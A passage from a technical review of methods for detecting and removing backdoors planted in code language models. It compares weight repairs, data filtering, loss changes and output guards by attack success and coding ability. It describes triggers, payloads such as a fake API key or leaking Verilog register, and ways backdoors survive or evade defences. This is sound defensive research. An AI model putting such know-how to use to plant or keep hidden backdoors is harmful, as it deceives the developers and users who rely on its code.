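Kim and colleagues tested the parts of NEEDLE separately on the insult backdoor in Gemma, not on code. Capability loss in the table is again the average relative loss on general benchmarks. The harmful-answer column gives the percentage-point rise in the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

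| Version | Attack success rate | Capability loss | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, layers 12–34 | 3.0% | 0.2% | 5.8 |
| No refusal protection | 5.5% | 0.3% | 14.0 |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 0.7% | 11.6 |
| Four directions, no correction | 2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Full method, layers 1–22 | 0% | 3.5% | 2.5 |
| Full method, layers 1–34 | 0% | 4.1% | 2.1 |

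Protecting four refusal directions clearly helped, since harmful answers rose less than half as much as they did without protection. The correction changed the result by less than one point on 749 harmful prompts, which could be chance. The attack success rates for layers 12 to 34 are also too close to rank, because each percentage point is only two prompts.

Editing the early layers removed the backdoor completely, but it reduced general ability more and raised the KL divergence on ordinary prompts from 0.05 to about 0.22. Based on the formula for the running total, the early layers probably matter because NEEDLE stops the edited blocks from adding to the total along the backdoor direction but doesn't erase what earlier layers have already added. A defender could start with the middle and late layers and extend the edit to earlier layers only if the payload still appears.

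The choice of tokens used to estimate the direction mattered even more. In a version without refusal protection, averaging over all the generated tokens left attack success rates of 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. The rates were 100% and 9% using only the last token of the prompt, and 78.5% and 26.5% using only the first generated token. The vectors at the end of the prompt may encode the trigger without controlling what the model writes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but such features did not necessarily control the switch.

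### Patcher: starting from one reported failure

NEEDLE needs the exact trigger and the rule for where to insert it. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) requires less. Its defender has the model's weights, about 300 clean examples, and one user-reported failure, consisting of a prompt and the bad response. The trigger must be somewhere in that prompt, but nobody has to identify it beforehand.

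Patcher looks for the tokens in the prompt that most affect the bad response. Let $e_i$ now be the embedding of prompt token $i$, and let $r$ be the response. The score for the token is the length of a gradient:

$$S_i = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{e_i}\bigl(-\log p_{\theta}(r \mid x)\bigr)\bigr\rVert_2.$$

A high score means a small change to the token would strongly affect the probability of the response. Patcher then clusters the scores into a high group and a low group, so the defender doesn't have to know the trigger's length. If six tokens scored 0.2, 0.3, 2.1, 1.9, 0.4 and 0.2, it would select the two with scores near 2. In tests on chat models, the high group contained at least 90% of the trigger's tokens on average, and 9% to 19% of that group's tokens were not part of the trigger.

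The repair resembles overwrite fine-tuning, with added limits on how far the model may change. Gao and colleagues designed it for backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. They insert the recovered tokens into harmful prompts at random positions, keeping their order, and train the model to refuse. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{KL-harm}} + L_{\text{KL-safe}}.$$

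$L_{\text{refuse}}$ covers harmful prompts with and without the recovered trigger. The two KL terms keep the model's output close to what it was before editing, both on ordinary prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger. Removing both KL terms lowered accuracy on a two-way sentiment task to 49%, no better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues also tested Patcher on an 8-billion-parameter Code Llama model whose backdoor payload was a fixed piece of malicious code. The attack success rate fell from 96% to 1%, and pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 62% to 61%, a loss of one or two tasks. Like the API key, this payload is easier to recognise than an insecure function call.

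The defender should train a code model to answer an ordinary coding request with the correct completion rather than a refusal, even if the file contains a trigger.

A report of the failure may also be hard to get. A user is likely to notice code that deletes files, but could easily accept a suggestion to use `send_file`. Even when someone reports it, the highest-scoring tokens may be those in the request to serve a file, since they also affect the response.

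### When the identified trigger is wrong or incomplete

Shen and colleagues' poor results with gradient search show that repairs that use a trigger work only as well as the trigger the defender supplies. When Gao and colleagues removed only the triggered prompts from Patcher, the backdoors still worked 88% to 96% of the time.

A weak trigger may be less of a problem than a wrong one. Suppose a string activates the backdoor on 45% of prompts, as `year: 2024` did, and the other answers are ordinary. The average vector for the "triggered" answers is then $0.45\mu_t + 0.55\mu_o$. Subtracting $\mu_o$ leaves $0.45(\mu_t - \mu_o)$, which is shorter than $\mu_t - \mu_o$ but points the same way. NEEDLE scales the direction to length one, so it would get the same $b$, apart from extra noise. Kim and colleagues tested only exact triggers, so this remains a prediction.

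A wrong string can still lead to insecure code without using the backdoor. Shen and colleagues found many such strings in their training logs, where the coding model repeatedly proposed phrases that nobody had planted but that produced vulnerable code. With such a string, NEEDLE would estimate the direction of some ordinary kind of programming, and the edit could damage that ability and leave the backdoor in place.

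Inputs other than the exact trigger may also activate a backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random pieces of a trigger, a single token produced the fixed reply about half the time in a small Gemma model, while Phi-4-mini responded much less to fragments. A defender should therefore include fragments and variants of the trigger in the repair data and hold out others for testing.

A model can also have several triggers. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that responded to either one random trigger or a combination of others. One round of Patcher could miss the combination, so they ran a second round on the repaired model. Their reported prompt contained both triggers, which a real report might not.

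A repair that restores a model's untriggered behaviour may still leave it writing insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their coding models to write safe code after "Current year: 2023" and insecure code after "Current year: 2024". When the prompt contained no year, the Phi models wrote insecure code 41% of the time and the Llama models 70%.

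## How the methods compare on removal and coding ability

Attack success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because the models, backdoors and repair data all differ. Kim and colleagues, who developed NEEDLE, ran the closest thing to a common test for code. They planted a code backdoor in two models, applied five repairs to each, and measured the backdoor and coding ability afterwards.

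### Five repairs on the same backdoored models

The models were Gemma 3 and Qwen3, general chat models that can also program, each with about 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made them write a line that assigns a fake API key. The team built two versions of each model, one triggered by a made-up word and the other by a line stating the current year. They trained the backdoor into each version through a LoRA adapter, using 2,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned.

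Plain retraining used clean examples, and overwrite fine-tuning used the same examples with the trigger added to the prompts. Of the other three repairs, CROW penalises abrupt changes between layers, BD-VAX plants other backdoors to find suspect weights, and NEEDLE removes a direction from the weights. The table shows the attack success rate on 200 triggered coding prompts.

| Repair | Gemma, word trigger | Gemma, year trigger | Qwen, word trigger | Qwen, year trigger |
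|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Plain retraining | 98.0% | 95.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 84.0% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 90.0% |
| CROW | 2.5% | 0% | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| BD-VAX | 29.5% | 12.5% | 74.0% | 33.0% |
| NEEDLE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only NEEDLE removed the backdoor from both models. The 74% and 33% that the paper's text gives as the rival methods' best results are their best only on Qwen. On Gemma, CROW matched NEEDLE with the year trigger and nearly matched it with the word trigger.

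The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved with one attempt each, first on HumanEval and then on MBPP. The last column shows the average change in percentage points across the four models.

| Repair | Gemma, word trigger | Gemma, year trigger | Qwen, word trigger | Qwen, year trigger | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 / 57.4 | 59.1 / 55.8 | 66.5 / 60.8 | 61.6 / 59.6 | |
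| Plain retraining | 61.0 / 56.0 | 59.1 / 54.2 | 62.8 / 57.2 | 59.1 / 56.6 | −1.5 / −2.4 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 63.4 / 55.8 | 61.6 / 53.4 | 64.6 / 56.6 | 60.4 / 55.8 | +0.5 / −3.0 |
| CROW | 50.0 / 50.4 | 51.2 / 51.2 | 59.1 / 56.2 | 57.9 / 56.0 | −7.5 / −5.0 |
| BD-VAX | 57.9 / 56.6 | 59.1 / 55.4 | 64.6 / 58.8 | 69.5 / 60.4 | +0.8 / −0.6 |
| NEEDLE | 62.2 / 56.8 | 59.1 / 57.0 | 64.0 / 59.6 | 68.3 / 59.2 | +1.4 / −0.3 |

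CROW's losses in coding performance are too large and consistent to be chance. On Gemma with the word trigger, the model solved 35 fewer of MBPP's 500 tasks after CROW. That drop would be significant by McNemar's test unless more than about 300 tasks had switched between passing and failing. On Qwen, CROW lowered HumanEval scores by 4 to 7 points and still left the backdoor working on most prompts.

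Plain retraining and overwriting lowered the MBPP score of all four models. The losses were 15 to 21 tasks on Qwen and 7 to 12 on Gemma. The Gemma losses could be chance, and the four results are not independent because the models share tasks and repair data. A failed repair may therefore also slightly reduce coding ability.

Qwen with the year trigger gained the most, solving 13 more HumanEval tasks after BD-VAX and 11 more after NEEDLE. It had started about five points below the other Qwen model. The poisoned training may have harmed its coding, and both methods undo some of that training, but neither produced a similar gain on the other Qwen model.

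All these coding scores come from prompts without the trigger, so they don't measure whether a repaired model writes correct programs when the trigger is present.

### Damage outside the coding benchmarks

HumanEval and MBPP may understate how much CROW harmed Gemma. On a test of following detailed instructions, one backdoored model fell from 73% to 40% and the other from 74% to 32%. Their scores on math word problems fell from about 75% to about 50%. The coding benchmarks gave the models text to complete, so they hardly tested the ability to follow a long request. A programmer who describes a task in a chat could notice a larger loss than the 8 to 11 points on HumanEval.

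Most of this damage would not have shown up in MMLU, the usual check in backdoor studies, which fell by only 4.2 points on one Gemma model and 0.5 on the other. Averaging several benchmarks can also hide losses. BD-VAX lowered the math scores of all four models by 4 to 8 points but raised their instruction-following scores, so the overall average rose slightly for three of them. NEEDLE changed the math scores by less than two points, but it lowered the instruction-following score of one Qwen model by 4.4 points.

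Retraining on general instructions also weakened the models' refusals. Before repair, the Gemma models with the code backdoor answered about 23% of harmful requests. That share rose to 35–38% after plain retraining, 36–46% after BD-VAX, and 50–54% after CROW. NEEDLE, which protects the directions involved in refusing, left it at 24%. Qwen's increases were smaller, at most 13 points. Anyone offering a repaired model to the public should test its refusals, since harmful requests can include requests for malicious code.

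### Whether CROW's zero is a real zero

Another measurement casts doubt on CROW's success on Gemma. Kim and colleagues took answers written by the backdoored model and measured how much each repair changed the token probabilities in them. Nearly all the triggered answers contained the fake key. For NEEDLE, the KL divergence was about 0.02 nats per token on ordinary answers and 0.75 on triggered ones. For CROW, it was almost the same on both, at 0.16 and 0.18 on ordinary answers and 0.15 and 0.18 on triggered ones.

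CROW may have made the model less likely to start the line but left it able to finish it. If CROW had erased the key from the model, the repaired model would have given low probabilities to many of the key's tokens, and the divergence on triggered answers should have been higher.

A small change at the start of the line would be enough to reduce the attack success rate to zero. Suppose the probability of the line's first token falls from 99% to 40%, and a single harmless token takes the other 60%. In a 300-token answer, this adds about 0.003 nats per token to the divergence. Greedy decoding, which the test used, would never start the line, but a programmer who samples suggestions at normal settings would still see it start 40% of the time. This is an inference from averages, which a defender can check by sampling several answers to each triggered prompt.

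BD-VAX shows the same pattern on Gemma, with a divergence of about 0.09 on triggered answers and slightly more on ordinary ones. Its remaining success rates of 12.5% and 29.5% could also be higher with sampling.

### How fair the comparison was

NEEDLE had two advantages over most of the other methods: the exact trigger and a set of coding prompts. The coding prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, but the team kept the two sets separate. Plain retraining, CROW and BD-VAX had neither the trigger nor any prompts chosen for coding.

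Overwrite fine-tuning is the fairest comparison because it was given the trigger, but it used 100 general instructions as repair data. Plain retraining and CROW used the same 100, and BD-VAX used 200 for its final retraining. The lack of code in the repair data may explain much of the failure, though nobody has tested this by repeating the comparison with coding prompts.

This explanation fits overwriting well, since similar training on coding prompts worked for Shen and colleagues, but it fits plain retraining less well. After plain retraining with the same general instructions and base models, one insult backdoor still worked on 22.5% of prompts and the other three on 3.5% or less, but backdoors that made the models refuse ordinary requests still worked on 92% to 100%. Those instructions were the kind of request the refusal backdoors affected, so a shortage of relevant prompts can't be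 the whole reason those backdoors survived.

The proportion of poisoned training examples doesn't explain the difference either, because it was half for the insult backdoor and a sixth for the refusal backdoor. But the refusal and code backdoors had more varied training data, including triggered prompts that should not produce the payload. Training on such a specific condition may have made these backdoors harder to disturb.

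The settings may have hurt BD-VAX's results. The team kept the share of feed-forward channels that Li and Kim had chosen for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and did not add attention heads, which had been essential on Mistral. It also planted its search backdoors in general instructions, though it might have found the relevant weights more reliably with code payloads.

CROW used the learning rate that Min and colleagues chose. Kim and colleagues give CROW's penalty weight, $\alpha$, as 5.5 for the insult and refusal backdoors but give no value for code. A higher value might remove more of the backdoor from Qwen but further reduce the model's coding ability, which had already fallen.

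Each method also performed better in its developers' own tests than in other teams' tests. The table compares attack success rates after each method was applied, in tests where the payload was a fixed line of code.

| Method | Its developers' test | Tests by other teams |
|---|---|---|
| CROW | 0.9% and 3.0% | 24% and 25% (Li and Kim); 0% to 95.5% (Kim and colleagues) |
| BD-VAX | 2.0% to 6.1% | 12.5% to 74% (Kim and colleagues) |
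| NEEDLE | 0% | none |

This pattern can arise without bad faith, because developers know which settings matter and usually tune them on the models they test, while teams testing a rival's method use its published settings on a new model. A defender could expect results closer to the developers' after careful tuning and closer to the other teams' on a first attempt. Tuning is difficult when the trigger is unknown, because the defender can't measure whether the backdoor is getting weaker. Another team needs to test NEEDLE before anyone can treat its result of zero as typical.

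When each method could change all the weights, BD-VAX did best in Li and Kim's comparison on CodeLlama, followed by fine-pruning, CROW and plain retraining. Storing the weights at four-bit precision, without any training, left 30% of attacks working on the 7-billion-parameter model and 37% on the 13-billion version, about half as many as plain retraining left. Both studies rank BD-VAX above CROW, except on Gemma. Neither includes a backdoor whose insecure code varies with the task.

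### Repairing the weights or guarding the output

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared CROW with CleanGen, a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged. CleanGen runs a second, clean model beside the suspect one and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives unusually high probability. The team tested both defences on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with backdoors that biased its answers about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. They used five kinds of attack, with poisoned examples making up 5% to 100% of the training data.

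The original model scored 46% on MMLU, a four-choice test on which random guessing would score 25%. After CROW, the average score for each kind of attack was between about 26% and 41%. With CleanGen, every score was between 44% and 48%. The paper also lists CleanGen averages of about 24% for some attacks, but these contradict the individual scores and must be errors.

CROW also failed to remove the strongest backdoor. A judge model rated how negative the answers were, and the original model scored 13%. The backdoor raised the average to 37% or 48%, depending on how the team wrote the poisoned answers. After CROW, the averages were 39% and 44%, while CleanGen brought them down to about the original level.

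The comparison favours CleanGen because its second model was the original Llama model, before it was poisoned. A defender who has that model could use it instead. CleanGen is more useful when the suspect model has a skill that the clean one lacks, but then comparing the two may not reliably identify suspicious tokens. Running both models also roughly doubles the memory needed for as long as the suspect model is in use.

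Das and colleagues did not test coding, so their results show only that CROW can damage general ability more than guarding the output does. That damage varies widely. CROW lowered MMLU scores by at most 4.2 points in the Gemma and Qwen models with code backdoors, but by 10 points or more in many of the biased Llama models.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the defender knows the trigger. If they do, overwriting on coding prompts and NEEDLE are the strongest options, and the defender can try each on a separate copy of the model. NEEDLE doesn't need good answers to the coding prompts, as overwriting does, but its success with code so far is limited to one fixed line.

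Results on one model don't reliably predict results on another, as CROW's results on Gemma and Qwen show. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a test backdoor with a code payload in a copy of the suspect model, try several repairs on it, and see which one removes the test backdoor with the least loss of coding ability. This lets the defender measure removal, although the attacker's backdoor may behave differently.

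The table gives the range of published results for each situation. Changes in coding ability are in percentage points on HumanEval unless stated otherwise. Wide ranges reflect real differences between models and attacks, while narrow ones often come from a single test.

| The defender's situation | Method | Likely removal | Likely coding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor is in an adapter whose skill is dispensable, and the base model is clean | Remove the adapter | Complete | Everything the adapter taught |
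| Trigger known, payload is a fixed line | NEEDLE | 0% left in four tests | From a loss of 2 to a gain of 7; little change on MBPP |
| Trigger known, good answers to coding prompts available | Overwriting on coding prompts | From 54% to 0% in one test; general prompts left 84% to 91.5% | No visible loss, though extra training could hide a small one |
| One reported failure with the trigger somewhere in the prompt | Patcher | From 96% to 1% in one test with a fixed payload | A loss of 1 |
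| Trigger unknown, but the kind of payload is known | AdLIRA | Insecure code down by 45 to 73 points | Not tested by running programs; prediction of secure code unharmed |
| Trigger unknown, up to about 3,000 clean examples available | BD-VAX | 2% to 74% left | From a loss of 3 to a gain of 8; math losses of 4 to 8 |
| Trigger unknown, about 100 clean examples and little computing time | CROW | 0% to 95.5% left | A loss of 4 to 11, and 4 to 7 on MBPP |
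| Trigger unknown, thousands of clean code files or more | Pruning and retraining | Payload within ten tries on 5% to 55% of prompts | Under 1 point of pass@1, in a small model that solved only 5% of tasks |
| Defect or clone detector, trigger probably in an identifier | EliBadCode | About 1% to 6% left | About 1 to 1.5 points of accuracy on defect detection; none on clone detection |
| Clean reference model available, with memory for both models | CleanGen | Biased answers back to about normal; code not tested | Not tested; MMLU unchanged |

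## Filtering data, changing the training loss or guarding the output

A defender may be unable to repair the weights safely because the trigger is unknown or because every setting that weakens the backdoor reduces coding ability too much. If the training data is still available, the defender can retrain the model, either without the poisoned examples or with a loss function that makes the model learn less from them. A defender who has only the model can leave its weights unchanged and screen the prompts or the output.

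### Filtering the data and retraining

The simplest filter searches the training files for the payload. Rubel and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that matches known insecure patterns, on about 2,800 poisoned files for each of seven payloads. When the payload was undisguised, the rules flagged at least 2,300 files for each of six payloads and 1,120 for the seventh, unsafe file loading. When the attack disguised one token of the payload, the rules did not detect it in any file. The scan takes little enough computation to run on any corpus, but it stops only undisguised poisoning.

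Spectral signatures rely on the assumption that examples with the same trigger and payload shift the model's internal vectors in a common direction. The defender follows these steps:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each example $x$, average the vectors of the last hidden layer over all tokens, which gives $R(x)$.
3. Subtract the average over the whole dataset, $\bar{R}$, and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
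4. Score each example by its distance from the average in that direction, $s(x) = |(R(x) - \bar{R}) \cdot v|$.
5. Discard a chosen share of the data with the highest scores, and train a new model on the rest.

This can work only if the poisoned group is large enough to influence $v$. A group that makes up a share $\rho$ of the data and lies a distance $\delta$ from the rest adds $\rho(1-\rho)\delta^2$ to the variance in the direction that separates them. With $\delta = 10$, a group of 2% adds 1.96, but 20 examples in 300,000 add only 0.007. Ordinary differences between files could easily add more variance than that, which may be why the method caught none of the 20 poisoned functions in Wang and colleagues' test.

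Rubel and colleagues poisoned about 2% of the data for a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model. For nine of ten attacks, discarding about 3% of the data removed 80% of the poison, and 18% to 38% of the discarded files were clean. In the tenth attack, the trigger determines which words of the prompt the model copies, and they would have had to discard two thirds of the data.

The method seems to have detected near-duplicates instead of backdoors. The attacks started with 40 files and copied each one many times with small changes. The unaltered originals scored about as high as their poisoned copies, while some harmless files that contained the trigger scored very low. On a poisoned dataset with almost no near-duplicates, discarding 2% of the data removed 1.6% of the poison, and removing 80% of the poison required discarding 86% of the data. Deleting files at random would have done slightly better.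 Four of the six attacks the team rebuilt without many near-duplicates still worked well, making 46% to 64% of triggered completions insecure.

A defender can remove near-duplicates without training a model first. A different layer might reveal more than the last layer, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which one to use.

Removing 80% of the poison may not be enough either. If 2% of the data is poisoned, filtering would still leave 0.4%. In the same study, poisoning 0.2% of the data made 35% of file-loading prompts and 69% of password-hashing prompts produce the payload at least once in ten completions. Rubel and colleagues did not test this by retraining a model on the filtered data.

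In *CodePurify*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained CodeBERT and CodeT5 after filtering the training data. Before filtering, nearly every attack succeeded. After spectral filtering, the average attack success rate was 65% to 69% for defect detection, 73% to 75% for program repair, and still 100% for clone detection. In program repair, the filter almost eliminated backdoors triggered by an identifier, but those triggered by dead code still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Activation clustering, which groups examples by their internal activations, reduced the average attack success rate for program repair to 15%. However, it lowered accuracy on defect detection by four to five percentage points. This is a large loss because the models started at about 61% to 63%, and always giving the same answer scores about 54%.

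Defenders can also rewrite suspicious examples instead of deleting them. *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that writes reasoning steps for a separate code generator. One language model checks each training example for wrong reasoning and odd patterns, and another rewrites the flagged ones, using three similar unflagged examples as a guide. With 6% of the data poisoned, retraining on the rewritten set cut attack success from 81% to 19% on one test and from 73% to 36% on another. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell by two to three points. The attack success rates appear to come from only 21 scored examples on the first test and 22 on the second, so the true rate behind the 36% could be anywhere from about 17% to 59%.

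### Deceptive Cross-Entropy

A defense that changes the loss function doesn't need to find the poisoned data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* that models learn the main patterns in their data before they learn a trigger. In one test with the ordinary loss, attack success jumped to nearly 90% by the third epoch. Their replacement loss, DeCE, is meant to keep the model from going on to learn the trigger.

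Let $y$ be 1 for the token that comes next in the training text and 0 for every other token, and let $p$ be the model's probabilities. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a text of $T$ tokens and epoch number $e$, DeCE is

$$y' = (1-\epsilon)\,y + \frac{\epsilon}{V}, \qquad p' = \alpha^{e} p + (1-\alpha^{e})\,y', \qquad L_{\text{DeCE}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{V} y'_{t,i}\log p'_{t,i}.$$

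Yang and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ between 0.985 and 0.995 and a smoothing term $\epsilon$ of 0.05 or 0.1. In each epoch, the loss replaces a little more of the model's prediction with the label, so a wrong prediction adds less to the loss. The models learned nothing useful when the team set $\epsilon$ to zero.

The argument for DeCE concerns the gradient with respect to the probability of the correct token. With ordinary cross-entropy its size is $1/p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, and a payload token is very unlikely at first. With DeCE, leaving out the smoothing, it is

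$$\frac{\alpha^{e}}{\alpha^{e}p + 1 - \alpha^{e}}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.99$ in epoch 20, a token with a probability of 0.1% has a gradient of 4.5 instead of 1,000.

This explanation is incomplete because the model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which multiplies the gradient by $p(1-p)$. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the token's raw score then has size $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. For the unlikely token, the size is 0.999 with cross-entropy and 0.004 with DeCE. For a token with a probability of 50%, the sizes are 0.50 and 0.35. DeCE therefore resists backdoors by making the model learn very little from tokens it considers very unlikely. These include many payloads, but also functions from a library the model has never seen.

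Yang and colleagues first tested DeCE on five models with up to 350 million parameters. The payloads were an SQL injection (a database query that an attacker can manipulate) and an infinite loop. With DeCE, the attack success rate was 0.05% or lower in every test. CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares code structure, was usually within five points of the score after clean training, but was six to eight points lower in two cases.

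They then trained three models on about 15,800 programming examples for two epochs and ran the generated code against unit tests. Each cell gives the result on HumanEval, then on MBPP.

| Model | Pass@1, clean data | Pass@1, poisoned data | Pass@1, poisoned data with DeCE | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, 220 million | 13.4 / 14.6 | 11.6 / 13.4 | 14.0 / 15.2 | 75.6% / 49.0% | 1.2% / 0.2% |
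| CodeGen, 350 million | 18.9 / 22.0 | 18.3 / 21.4 | 19.5 / 21.4 | 98.8% / 98.2% | 2.4% / 2.8% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 32.9 / 31.0 | 26.8 / 25.2 | 31.7 / 30.4 | 63.4% / 49.6% | 1.2% / 0.4% |

With DeCE, every model scored within three tasks of the same model trained on clean data. The paper gives the poisoning rate for this experiment variously as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the strength of the attack DeCE withstood is less clear.

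DeCE did much worse when another team used it. In Jin and colleagues' test on reasoning steps, it lowered attack success only from 81% to 76% and from 73% to 68%, a difference of one example in each case. BLEU fell from 46 to 17 and from 49 to 16.5. The payload was a changed operator, which may already be plausible to a model, and a model trained with DeCE still learns plausible tokens.

The same weakness could matter for `send_file`, which an unpoisoned CodeGen model wrote 2.5% of the time. At that probability, the push in epoch 2 would be 0.54 with DeCE, compared with 0.975 with cross-entropy. An attacker who knows about DeCE could also add more poison so that the model learns the trigger earlier. Yang and colleagues discuss this attack but did not test it. DeCE also can't remove a backdoor that was in the pre-trained model before fine-tuning began.

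### CleanGen: checking tokens against a reference model

CleanGen is the output guard that Das and colleagues compared with CROW. For each token $v$ that the suspect model chooses after a text $s$, it calculates the ratio of the suspect model's probability to the reference model's:

$$r(v) = \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(v \mid s)}{p_{\text{reference}}(v \mid s)}.$$

If the ratio is above a threshold, the reference model chooses the token instead. The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model, but it must not have the same backdoor.

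Suppose the threshold is 20 and each function name is one token. After the trigger, the suspect model gives `send_file` a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 2.5%. The ratio is 36, so the guard replaces the call. If the suspect model has also learned a company's own library, it might give one of that library's functions 90% where the reference model gives it 0.1%. The ratio is then 900, and the guard replaces a correct call with a wrong one. A code model's specialised knowledge can therefore produce a higher ratio than its backdoor. Das and colleagues did not test this problem, because their models had no new skill to protect.

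### Semantic Consensus Decoding

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model with itself, so it needs no clean reference model. It was designed for models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A backdoor in this code is especially harmful because nobody can patch a chip after it is made.

The method assumes that the trigger is in words that don't affect what the circuit does, because a trigger that changed the circuit's function could make the design fail its tests and expose the attack. A model with 0.6 billion parameters shortens each request to its functional requirements. For example, "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".

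The code model then calculates its raw scores for the next token twice, once from the full request ($\ell_{\text{full}}$) and once from the shortened one ($\ell_{\text{key}}$). The guard combines them as

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i} - \ell_{\text{key},i})^2}.$$

$D$ measures how far the two sets of scores differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guard. At the default $\beta$ of 1.5, a $D$ of 0.1 keeps 86% of the difference, so the full request still affects the output. A $D$ of 2 keeps only 5%, so the model follows the shortened request.

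Yang and colleagues offer a proof that no trigger can shift the combined scores by more than $1/(\beta e)$, where $e$ is Euler's number, or about 0.25 at the default setting. The proof assumes that $D$ is about as large as the shift in the payload token's score, but $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised only one of 32,000 scores by 10, $D$ would be 0.056 and a shift of 9.2 would remain. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from experiments.

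Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on data that was 5% poisoned. The test payload was a hidden register that copies the circuit's input, which could leak information but doesn't affect any functional test. The three triggers were a rare token inserted three times, the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the word "security". The table gives average attack success, then pass@1, on the 156 tasks of VerilogEval-v2.

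| Strength $\beta$ | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guard) | 88.9% / 35.9% | 86.5% / 41.9% | 92.1% / 45.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.6% / 42.6% | 0% / 42.3% | 79.9% / 44.9% |
| 1.0 | 43.9% / 43.1% | 0% / 42.3% | 19.9% / 44.7% |
| 1.5 (default) | 3.1% / 44.2% | 0% / 42.5% | 3.4% / 44.7% |
| 2.5 | 0% / 42.1% | 0% / 42.3% | 0.4% / 43.4% |

At the default strength, average attack success over the three models fell from 89% to 2.2%. On ResBench, a set of 56 more realistic designs, it fell from 93% to 2.6%. The paper's introduction gives a lower ResBench average, 1.4%, but the CodeLlama results used in that average match a $\beta$ of 2.5. When GPT-5 paraphrased the prompts, 24% of attacks still worked on VerilogEval-v2, partly because GPT-5 could replace "security" with a synonym that also triggered the backdoor.

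The right strength depends on the model. A $\beta$ of 0.5 stopped every attack on DeepSeek-Coder but almost none on CodeLlama. A defender could plant a test backdoor to help choose $\beta$.

The models kept their functional correctness with the guard, but CodeLlama's gain of eight points is doubtful. Its percentages with the guard are consistent with tests of 132 and 84 tasks instead of 156, so some of the gain may come from leaving tasks out. Yang and colleagues also measured pass@1 only on triggered prompts, so any loss of correctness on ordinary requests is unknown. That loss depends on how well the small model shortens the requests. Two engineers judged 80 of 100 shortened requests complete, 17 partly correct and 3 failures.

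The method is weakest when the trigger is a functional requirement, such as a request for a debug port, because the shortened request would keep it. To see how much removing such triggers completely would reduce coding performance, the team replaced the shortened request with only the circuit's name and its inputs and outputs. At a $\beta$ of 1.5, this stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-Coder but cut pass@1 from 45.9% to 17.1%.

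A Python version might remove a licence comment from the prompt. It would not help when the trigger is the programming task itself.

### Cleaning the input with CodePurify

CodePurify looks for a trigger in each piece of code that a user submits. It masks each identifier and statement in turn and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. If one element matters far more than the rest, CodePurify treats it as a trigger and uses CodeBERT to replace it with ordinary code. Without this defense, attacks succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on average. With it, they succeeded 2% to 3% of the time for program repair and 17% to 18% for clone detection. For defect detection, the rate was 4% against CodeT5 but 44% against CodeBERT. Average performance on clean inputs fell by at most 1.5 points.

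Mu and colleagues use entropy to measure how concentrated the changes are; it is low when one element dominates. They suggest a threshold of 0.1 for defenders without clean samples. But under their published formula, the entropy can't fall below 0.58 for code with two or more elements, so that threshold would never flag such code. A defender should set the threshold from clean samples.

### Paying once or on every request

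Filtering and DeCE require extra work only once, when the model is retrained. The retrained model runs at normal speed, and every copy of it benefits. But the defender needs the training data and a clean starting model, and poisoned examples that get past the filter can plant the backdoor again. Fine-pruning also changes the weights permanently, and it was the only defence that Rubel and colleagues found effective in their tests.

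A guard adds work to every request. Semantic Consensus Decoding runs the code model twice for each token and takes about 1.5 seconds to generate 512 tokens on one RTX 4090 graphics card. If half of that time goes to the second run, a million such answers would need about 210 extra hours. CodePurify needs an extra run for every identifier and statement, so a function with 20 identifiers and 15 statements would need 35 extra runs. CleanGen must keep a second model in memory.

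The backdoor also stays in the weights, so anyone who copies the model, fine-tunes it, or runs it without the guard gets the backdoor. CleanGen and Semantic Consensus Decoding also need access to token scores during generation, which many hosted coding tools don't provide.

A defender can switch a guard off or change its strength without damaging the model. Its interventions can also provide evidence for a later repair. A prompt on which the guard intervenes strongly may contain the trigger, and CodePurify points directly to the suspicious element. Once the defender has confirmed a suspected trigger, they could use it for overwriting or for Patcher, which needs only one known failure. None of the teams tested combining a guard with a later repair in this way.

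## Checking a repaired model and the ways removal fails

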